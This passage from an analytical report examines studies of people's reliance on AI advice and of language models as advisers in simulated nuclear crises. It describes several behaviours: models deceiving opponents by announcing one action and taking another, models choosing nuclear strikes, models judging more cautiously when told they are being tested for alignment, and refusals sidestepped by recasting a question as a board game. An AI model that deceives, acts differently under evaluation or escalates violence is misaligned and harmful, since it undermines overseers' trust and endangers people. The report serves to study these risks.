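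In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. This suggests people can tell good advice from bad to some extent when they have a reason to try and can see their mistakes. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it can't show which mattered more. The paid group still followed 58% of the wrong advice, and on average did no better with the model (63.3%) than on a single puzzle without it (64.2%).

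According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their evidence is seven trick puzzles, which is thin support for such a broad claim. But they also found that people who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice. This suggests that people rely on AI partly because they trust it, not only because it is convenient.

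### Help that leaves more AI errors uncorrected

In both of those studies, the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used errors that models make on their own. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying in a conversation or whether a robot's plan was dangerous. They chose sets of questions that both people and models often got wrong, and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

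People and models had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. People without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

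| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | Accuracy where Gemini was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 64.5% | – | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they had the right answer on about 280 of Sonnet's errors, down from about 500 without its help. They made up most of this loss by doing 7.3 points better on the questions Sonnet got right. The help therefore made little difference for someone who just wants answers, but was harmful for someone whose job is to catch the model's mistakes. With Gemini's help, people became slightly more accurate overall but much worse at correcting Gemini.

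Trust in the model may not be the main cause. Sonnet's suggestions appeared in random order, without its ranking or confidence, so people couldn't defer to its top-ranked answer. In one set of questions about lying, when that answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the right one, which is probably worse than choosing at random. People seem to have found the wrong answer, or the reason given for it, convincing even though they didn't know Sonnet had ranked it first.

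The comparison is also weak because Shi and colleagues collected the groups in separate studies and couldn't establish that people were assigned to them at random. On a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, but Sonnet gave that advice without the web search it had when the researchers measured its own accuracy. Some people were therefore following worse advice than the benchmark score implies. The result is a good reason to measure corrections separately, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how many corrections this kind of help prevents.

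### Evidence that people rely on AI too little

Before chatbots, research on advice mostly found that people gave it too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, though moving halfway would make them more accurate. The best evidence that people still do something similar with language models comes from ChatBench, a collection of conversations.

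In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people questions from the MMLU exam in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and had them discuss each one with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer. Some answered alone before talking to the chatbot, and others went straight to it.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed 2,199 answers from people who first answered alone and then received a definite recommendation from a chatbot. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after the recommendation. People with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, but would have got 88.4% right if they had always followed its recommendations. People with Llama got 79.5% right, about the same as the model's 78.7%.

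Kong and colleagues' published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the four cases:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, person's final answer right | 936 | 752 |
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 89 | 66 |
| AI wrong, person's final answer right | 51 | 74 |
| AI wrong, person's final answer wrong | 84 | 147 |

People with GPT-4o rejected its advice in 89 cases where it was right and corrected it in 51 where it was wrong, so they got 38 fewer right answers than if they had always followed it. In this sense they relied on it too little. But they also gave a wrong answer in 84 of the 135 cases (62%) where GPT-4o was wrong, though in some of these they may have chosen a different wrong option. The same people made both kinds of error, and under-reliance led to more wrong answers in total only because GPT-4o was right so often.

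### A model of how people combine advice with what they know

Kong and colleagues explain such results with a mathematical model of a question that has two possible answers and a set of clues, each of which points to one answer but may mislead. In the model, four quantities determine how well a person does with an AI's help.

1. **Capability** measures how much evidence someone has. A person or an AI with more clues, or better ones, has a higher capability. Call the person's capability *h* and the AI's *a*. Someone with capability *h* who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(*h*/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above the mean.
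2. **Overlap**, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. At 0, everything the AI contributes is new. At 1, the person already has all of it.
3. **Awareness of overlap**, *α*, is how well the person allows for the repetition. At 1 they allow for it fully, and at 0 they treat the AI's evidence as entirely new.
4. **Trust**, *β*, is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence as a multiple of the weight they think it deserves after allowing for overlap. A value below 1 is undertrust and a value above 1 is overtrust.

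The person adds up the two bodies of evidence, multiplying their own by a weight *w*_H and the AI's by a weight *w*_A, and chooses the answer that the total favours. The weights are:

*w*_H = (*h* − *αλa*) / (*h* − *α*²*λ*²*a*)

*w*_A = *β* × *h*(1 − *αλ*) / (*h* − *α*²*λ*²*a*)

If the person ignores overlap, *α* is 0, so their own evidence has a weight of 1 and the AI's has a weight of *β*. The probability that they are right is then:

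Φ( (*h* + *βa*) / √(2(*h* + *β*(*β* + 2*λ*)*a*)) )

Suppose a person with capability 1 already has all of the AI's clues but ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, so that *h*, *λ* and *β* are all 1. Alone, the person is right with probability Φ(√0.5), or 76.0%. The formula gives Φ(1.1/√2.6), or 75.2%, with an AI of capability 0.1, and Φ(1.3/√3.8), or 74.8%, with an AI of capability 0.3. The last column of the table shows the results if all of the AI's clues were new.

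| AI's capability | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI, full overlap ignored | Person with AI, no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 76.0% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 76.0% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Accuracy falls because the person counts some clues twice. Suppose they have ten equally good clues. An AI with capability 0.1 has one of them, so the person counts that clue twice, and if it is misleading, it has twice the effect. With capability 0.3, the person counts three clues twice. When the AI has all ten, the person counts every clue twice, so the clues' relative weights are the same as before and accuracy returns to 76.0%. A more capable AI can therefore make someone less accurate over part of the capability range.

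Undertrust partly protects against this mistake. If the person gave the AI's evidence half its apparent weight, accuracy with the second AI would be 75.6% instead of 74.8%. But even with full trust, the harm in this example is never more than about 1.3 percentage points. A person who ignores overlap and trusts the AI fully is harmed only when the overlap is above 50%. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap in the ChatBench data are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. A second method gave higher figures, 48% and 37%, but these are also below 50%.

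The estimate for trust is 0.285, which means that people gave the chatbots' evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale, so this is a much bigger discount than it sounds. Suppose the AI's evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1 for one answer, and the person's own evidence justifies odds of 3 to 1 for the other. If none of the evidence overlaps, the person should switch, because 16 is greater than 3. But if the person gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight, its odds shrink to the fourth root of 16, or 2 to 1, and the person keeps the less likely answer.

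I doubt people distrusted the chatbots as much as this estimate suggests. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in about 50 attempts, a figure the participants never saw. Two models can write equally convincing answers to a question even if one always gets it right and the other gets it right 60% of the time. Someone who can't tell the answers apart will give the first model's answer too little weight, even if they have a sensible view of its overall accuracy.

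The undertrust also had only a modest effect on accuracy. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, using the AI's record on the question and the person's stated confidence. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

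### What a broad model does to overlap

The following is an inference from Kong and colleagues' model, as they don't study breadth. If an AI picks up clues at random from those available in a field, its expected overlap with a person is the share of the field's clues that the person has, however capable the AI is. If a model learns about 19 more fields, its expected overlap with a tax adviser on tax therefore stays the same, but the adviser now also asks it about the other 19.

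Suppose the adviser has 60% of the relevant clues in tax and 5% in each of 19 other fields. If the adviser asks equally often about all 20, the average overlap is (0.60 + 19 × 0.05) / 20, or about 8%. A broad language model should therefore usually lower the average overlap, because people use it for subjects they know little about. Most of what it contributes is new to them, so there is little to count twice. In Kong and colleagues' model, this makes the advice more valuable and gives people a reason to rely on it.

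However, their model assumes that the AI accurately conveys how strong its evidence is, and a chatbot that guesses fluently doesn't. If its evidence justifies odds of only 2 to 1 and the reader takes it as 16 to 1, the reader is giving it four times its proper weight in log odds. With no overlap, someone who always did this would do worse than they would alone whenever the AI had less than half their capability. That could easily happen in the reader's own field. In a field where the reader knows almost nothing, even a mediocre AI would have more than half their capability, so following it would still be better than guessing, though it could be much worse than asking a specialist or putting off the decision.

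Breadth could also raise overlap over time if people learn most of what they know about other fields from models. Someone might form an opinion about a trade dispute from one chatbot's account, then ask another chatbot about it a few days later. If the two models learned from much the same text, their agreement adds little evidence, but the person can easily take it as a second opinion and count the same evidence twice.

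### Why the studies disagree

The studies of overtrust and undertrust disagree less about behaviour than their conclusions suggest. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in their later one with pay and feedback, and in the ChatBench data, people followed about the same share of right advice:

| | Share of advice that was right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
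| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | 93% | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | About half | 92% | 58% |
| ChatBench, GPT-4o | 88% | 91% | At most 62% |
| ChatBench, Llama-3.1-8b | 79% | 92% | At most 67% |

The comparison is rough, because people chose when to consult the model in Shaw and Nave's experiments but had to talk to it in ChatBench. Still, the main difference between the studies is how often the AI was wrong. If people follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, an experiment where the AI is always wrong can show only over-reliance, and one where it is always right can show only under-reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments are close to the first case, and ChatBench with GPT-4o is fairly close to the second. Ordinary use of a leading model is probably more like ChatBench, though perhaps less so on hard questions outside the user's field.

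Pay also matters. ChatBench participants earned money for right answers, as did the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who were best at rejecting wrong advice. The sums were tiny, so it isn't clear how people would behave when a company or a patient's health is at stake. They might check more carefully, or they might want an adviser's reassurance more.

The studies also differ in how much people knew. Without help, people got 61% of the ChatBench questions right, 46% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and only about 28% of the film questions. Someone who has worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, but someone who never noticed a film detail, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, has nothing to compare. People who ask about many fields usually have no answer of their own either. The studies differ in too many other ways, though, to show that knowledge caused the difference in trust.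 Hard questions could also make people trust the AI less, if they reject its answers because they can't follow the explanations.

People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given, and Kong and colleagues used only the ChatBench participants who had answered alone first. Chang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. People who went straight to the chatbot were 9 points more accurate with GPT-4o than with Llama, while the gap for those who answered first was only 5 points. But both gaps are much smaller than 25 points, so commitment to an earlier answer can't be the whole explanation. People also left out parts of the question when they talked to the chatbot, and caught some of Llama's mistakes.

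All of these questions had known answers, which strategic decisions usually lack. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, and that they scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. An executive who already wants to buy a rival might therefore ignore a model that advises against it and accept a weak argument from one that agrees. Most participants were also online workers answering short questions, so studies of officers, officials and executives are better evidence about high-stakes decisions.

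### Whether breadth causes the trust

None of these experiments shows that people rely on models because the models know about many fields. The researchers varied whether people had an AI, whether its advice was right and the consequences of a mistake, but not how broad the AI's knowledge seemed. People may have followed the advice because it was quick, because it sounded sure, or because they had no better idea. The trivia experiment in which people expected an AI's scores to be similar across subjects comes closer, but it measured people's expectations, not whether they took the AI's advice.

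Researchers could test whether an assistant's breadth of knowledge affects how much people trust its advice. One group would see it correctly answer 12 questions in 12 fields, including tax, virology and naval history. The other would see it correctly answer 12 questions in naval history alone. The questions would be equally difficult, and the answers equally long and confident. Both groups would then face the same problem, such as where to build a warehouse, in a field where neither had seen the assistant answer questions. A random half of each group would receive correct advice and the other half wrong advice, with the same two versions used in both groups. Participants would earn money for a good decision, and would separately rate how much the assistant knew and how well it reasoned.

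If the first group followed more of the wrong advice, breadth would have increased reliance. Each group would need about 1,500 people who received wrong advice for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share who followed it.

Right answers in 12 fields are better evidence about a thirteenth field than 12 right answers in one, so relying more on the assistant wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. The researchers could therefore add a problem that needs many dependent steps but no specialist knowledge, such as scheduling deliveries under invented rules, and measure how often the assistant solves such problems. If the first group rated the assistant's reasoning more highly and gave its schedule more weight than its success rate justified, while the second group did not, people would be wrongly inferring strong reasoning from broad knowledge. If the first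 group followed the assistant more but rated its reasoning no higher, something else would have to be the cause, such as a belief that it knew the facts.

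## How models behave as advisers in wars and crises

A government in a crisis usually can't tell good advice from bad, even afterwards.

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They had almost no precedents, because two nuclear powers had never come so close to war. They also lacked important information. For example, they didn't know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders were trying to anticipate their moves, so a move that had worked once might fail the next time. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the crisis ended without a war. That doesn't prove he was right, because nobody knows what an air strike would have led to, and the blockade may have been a dangerous gamble that succeeded by luck.

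Serious crises are so rare that observers can learn very little about an adviser's judgment from results. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and another's 60%. An observer would need about 350 decisions from each, all of similar difficulty, to have a good chance of telling them apart. No government faces that many serious crises in a generation. Developers have the same difficulty judging advice when they train a model, because no program can check whether a blockade was the right choice.

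### Knowing the literature on strategy

A model can still learn from the large literature on strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed how threats and commitments work, and the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder that runs from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed how leaders misread each other's intentions. A model that has learned from this work can discuss a crisis in the vocabulary of an experienced strategist, so a listener may think it has a strategist's experience.

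The literature often supports opposite moves, and deciding which argument applies takes judgement. Schelling's work gives a leader reasons to stand firm, since backing down can make later threats less believable, while Jervis's gives reasons to hold back, since the opponent may be frightened rather than aggressive.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 led rival nuclear powers. One copy warned of "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", which is Jervis's point. It then argued that backing down would encourage every rival worldwide, which is closer to Schelling's, and chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes. A student would get credit for each argument in an essay, but making both doesn't show that the model had a good reason to prefer the second.

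Models may also give aggressive advice because of the literature they are trained on. In the essay *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings that are absent from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie could not test it.

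### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed study of models in this kind of crisis. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army.

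Each turn went as follows:

1. Both models assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and their own abilities.
2. Both predicted the opponent's next action.
3. Each announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.
4. The side with the more forceful action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and fighting wore down both sides' forces.
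5. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

A side won outright with a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise the side that was ahead at the end won. Models chose from 30 actions and saw only the descriptions, not the values that the program used for scoring:

| Type of action | Number of options | Value | Examples |
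| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender; a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Return to the starting position | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to where they were |
| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protests; all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration"; one tactical strike |
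| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes; a final warning |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The models kept track of each other's reputations and tried to exploit them. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of the time at middle levels, it went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, after GPT-5.2 had spent 18 turns making threats that it often didn't carry out, Gemini predicted that its own larger arsenal would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 then chose multiple nuclear strikes.

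This is good evidence that the models could reason through several dependent steps about what an opponent believed. It is weaker evidence for Payne's claim that they deceive spontaneously, because they had to give both a public announcement and a private action every turn, which encouraged them to make the two different. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines had different stories, including some in which defeat would destroy the model's country. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

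Payne describes another exchange as one in which a model saw a danger but failed to act on it. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but predicted only a nuclear threat, and lost to a full-scale nuclear attack. But GPT-5.2 had chosen another threat, a final warning, and the accident rule turned it into an attack, so Gemini's forecast was better than the outcome suggests. It is hard to judge a decision by its result, even in a game with complete records.

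### Why no model made a concession

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

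The game's rules are a simpler explanation. The more forceful side gained territory, so a player who conceded would normally lose more territory than one who returned to the starting position, and would get little in exchange. The stories also gave players reasons not to give way. In one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and in another, failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". A person who wanted to win this game might never concede either, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

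Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing a rule, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic. They could keep the story but change the scoring so that a timely concession sometimes wins, and tell the models. If the models still never conceded, they would probably be following a habit from their training. If they began to concede when it helped, their behaviour in Payne's games would look more like competent play under harsh rules.

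### What the 95% figure refers to

News reports focused on one figure, 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one tactical nuclear weapon was used in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to nuclear signalling in its headline but later quoted Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

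Both versions come from Payne's paper, which reports the same count for two different results. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In 20 of the 21, at least one side also reached a value of 450 or more, which the paper labels "tactical nuclear use". The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself.

That label is too broad, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender (850), and the other prepares a strategic strike as a last warning (950). A game could therefore count as tactical use without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If there were no others, at most three of the 20 games involved threats alone, so someone used nuclear weapons in 17 to 20 games, or 81 to 95%. The press version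 is at worst a moderate exaggeration.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. The critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the game's accidents could only make an action more extreme, and that the original paper still counts the results as the models' behaviour.

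According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model chose an action at or above the 450 mark at most 11% of the time. This is compatible with the 95% figure. An average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 choices. If each choice had a one in ten chance of reaching 450, independently of the others, 96% of games would include at least one such choice. The share of choices better describes a model's typical advice, but the share of games matters more for safety, since a single nuclear strike can change a whole crisis.

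### Comparisons with people

Payne thinks the models' reasoning is real but differs from human patterns. He rates Claude's analysis as comparable to graduate-level work, and finds that all three models reason in ways that scholars of international relations would recognise. The main difference is that leaders have avoided any use of nuclear weapons since 1945, while the models treated a limited strike as one more step and became reluctant only near total destruction. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He also says the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet tested it enough. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) adds that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but that a tendency to deceive or take risks matters wherever models support important decisions.

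To show that models differ from people, researchers have to give both the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and unable to take account of meaningful differences between opponents. The original wording, quoted in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is milder: the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but few later studies have used professionals.

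*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33% of the time in the second, after the scenario had advanced. The second-round figures are hardly better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and random choices would have matched about 17 to 33% of the time.

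Part of the drop occurs because the exercise with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round and so isn't in the second-round figures. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability and reasoned little about how to defeat an adversary, which is almost the opposite of what Payne saw. How a model reasons about strategy apparently depends a good deal on the exercise. Solopova and colleagues caution that agreement with the students doesn't measure the quality of a decision, since the students could have been wrong.

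In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes results that also contrast with Payne's. His simulations involved real states and included a conflict over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a conventional campaign, and the use usually stayed limited. Exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. But Keay had given the model doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, so some of the agreement may come from the model repeating that material.

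### Benchmarks of foreign-policy advice

Long games are expensive to run, so other researchers have asked models many short questions. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* with the company Scale AI. It has 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and each scenario offers two or three possible responses. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios, which gave them 66,473 observations.

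When the only choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. The two must therefore have given opposite advice in at least 28% of cases, so a ministry's choice of software could change the recommendation it receives. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. They also strongly favoured cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain.

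CSIS calls these patterns biases, and they may be. But countries have different forces, allies and enemies, so good advice for France could be bad advice for China. Giving countries different advice is a bias only if nothing about the countries justifies it, and the benchmark can't establish that.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), by several of the same researchers, contains 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked eight models every question five times, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

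The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their responses and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's games, partly because each game gives a model many opportunities. At 2% per choice, about 47% of games with 31 choices would include nuclear use. That is still well below Payne's result, so the winner-takes-all rules and the longer build-up probably made a difference as well.

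To test framing, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The additions increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Which country the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged across models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since the models sometimes cited a country's own doctrine, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

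The models also disagreed with themselves. The table shows how often each gave the same answer to an escalation question all five times, and how often its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options:

| Model | Same answer five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
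| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Across all eight models, all five answers agreed on 43% of the questions. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would repeat it five times in a row on only about 44% of questions. But an official who asks once sees one answer with a confident rationale, and no sign that the model might answer differently if asked again. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so it's unclear whether experts would be more consistent.

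### Simulated stakes and awareness of a test

Games may make models look more willing to use nuclear weapons than they would be as real advisers. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but took part when he presented the same decision as a move in a board game.

Other tests could make models look too peaceful. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian deaths. Half the time he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which lowered every model's score and reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without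 the added sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

The sentence both announces a test and mentions human values, so models might have become more cautious simply because of the mention of values. Chupilkin didn't test whether they would recognise an evaluation without being told. The result does show that one sentence can change which considerations drive a model's advice, even when the facts about the war stay the same.

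The language a model reasons in can have an even larger effect. In Touchent's scenario, only one side has nuclear weapons, and it is already winning with one move left. A launch can't provoke retaliation, but it isn't needed to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised launches from 40% to 93% of runs. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% and often brought up the morality of killing millions. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

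Benchmarks with two fixed options also can't record proposals for conditional cooperation, which real advisers spend much of their time on. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "None of the above" on a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time to propose cooperation of this kind.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

Small changes can make models less aggressive as well as more so. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. They scored each nation's actions, giving negative values to peace talks and disarmament and 60 to a nuclear attack. The average score in the ordinary set-up was 6.37.

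Asking the model to write down ideas for reducing tension before it acted lowered the average by 57%, to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its output as far as possible lowered the average by 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%, so extra knowledge helped much less than an instruction about what to consider. There had been about six nuclear attacks over ten runs, and there were none when the model was told to consider de-escalation.

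Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model in one scenario, and they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model that de-escalates when told to hasn't necessarily become a better strategist. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's restraint limited the violence but also led it to lose every game against another model. Users could presumably get more escalation just as easily by asking for it. An official who already favours a strike may therefore get support for one without noticing that the wording of the question produced it.

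### Depth without an answer key

Researchers can grade parts of a strategic decision even if they can't grade the whole. Payne's models had to predict the opponent's next action, which the game then revealed. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Although the scale goes up to 1,000, an error of 85 points can be large, because all 11 types of pressure without nuclear weapons lie between 3 and 100. A model could predict a diplomatic protest, face a full-scale invasion, and be wrong by only 77 points. Payne also gives no simple baseline, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, so it is hard to say how much insight the forecasts required.

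Winning is another partial measure. Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, which shows some skill under Payne's rules. But it played no human opponents, and luck can strongly affect the results of only 12 games.

Inconsistent advice can reveal poor judgement even if nobody knows the right move. If a model recommends a nuclear strike when it reasons in English and rejects one when it reasons in Japanese, at least one recommendation must be wrong, because a launch that kills millions and a refusal to launch are not close to equally good. Consistency is much weaker evidence of good judgement, because a model can give the same bad advice every time. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

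## How officers, officials and executives use AI advice

A model that recommends a nuclear strike does no harm unless someone with the power to order one takes the recommendation seriously. The argument that models' breadth of knowledge leads people to defer to them extends even to strategic decisions. Officers, officials and executives clearly use language models a great deal, but there is much less evidence about how far they follow the advice.

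### What officials use models for

The largest documented case is the US military. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when President Trump's second term began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 used it almost every day.

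*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than the 1.7 million people reported to have ever used the platform. That total was probably out of date, since the Pentagon had already given it three weeks earlier.

Most of this use seems to be office work. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a person familiar with the matter who describes routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Staff have also used the platform to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). A clerk who asks for a shorter version of a contract isn't deferring to the model on strategy, so the number of users is a poor measure of deference. The work may change, because the Pentagon plans to put the leading models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

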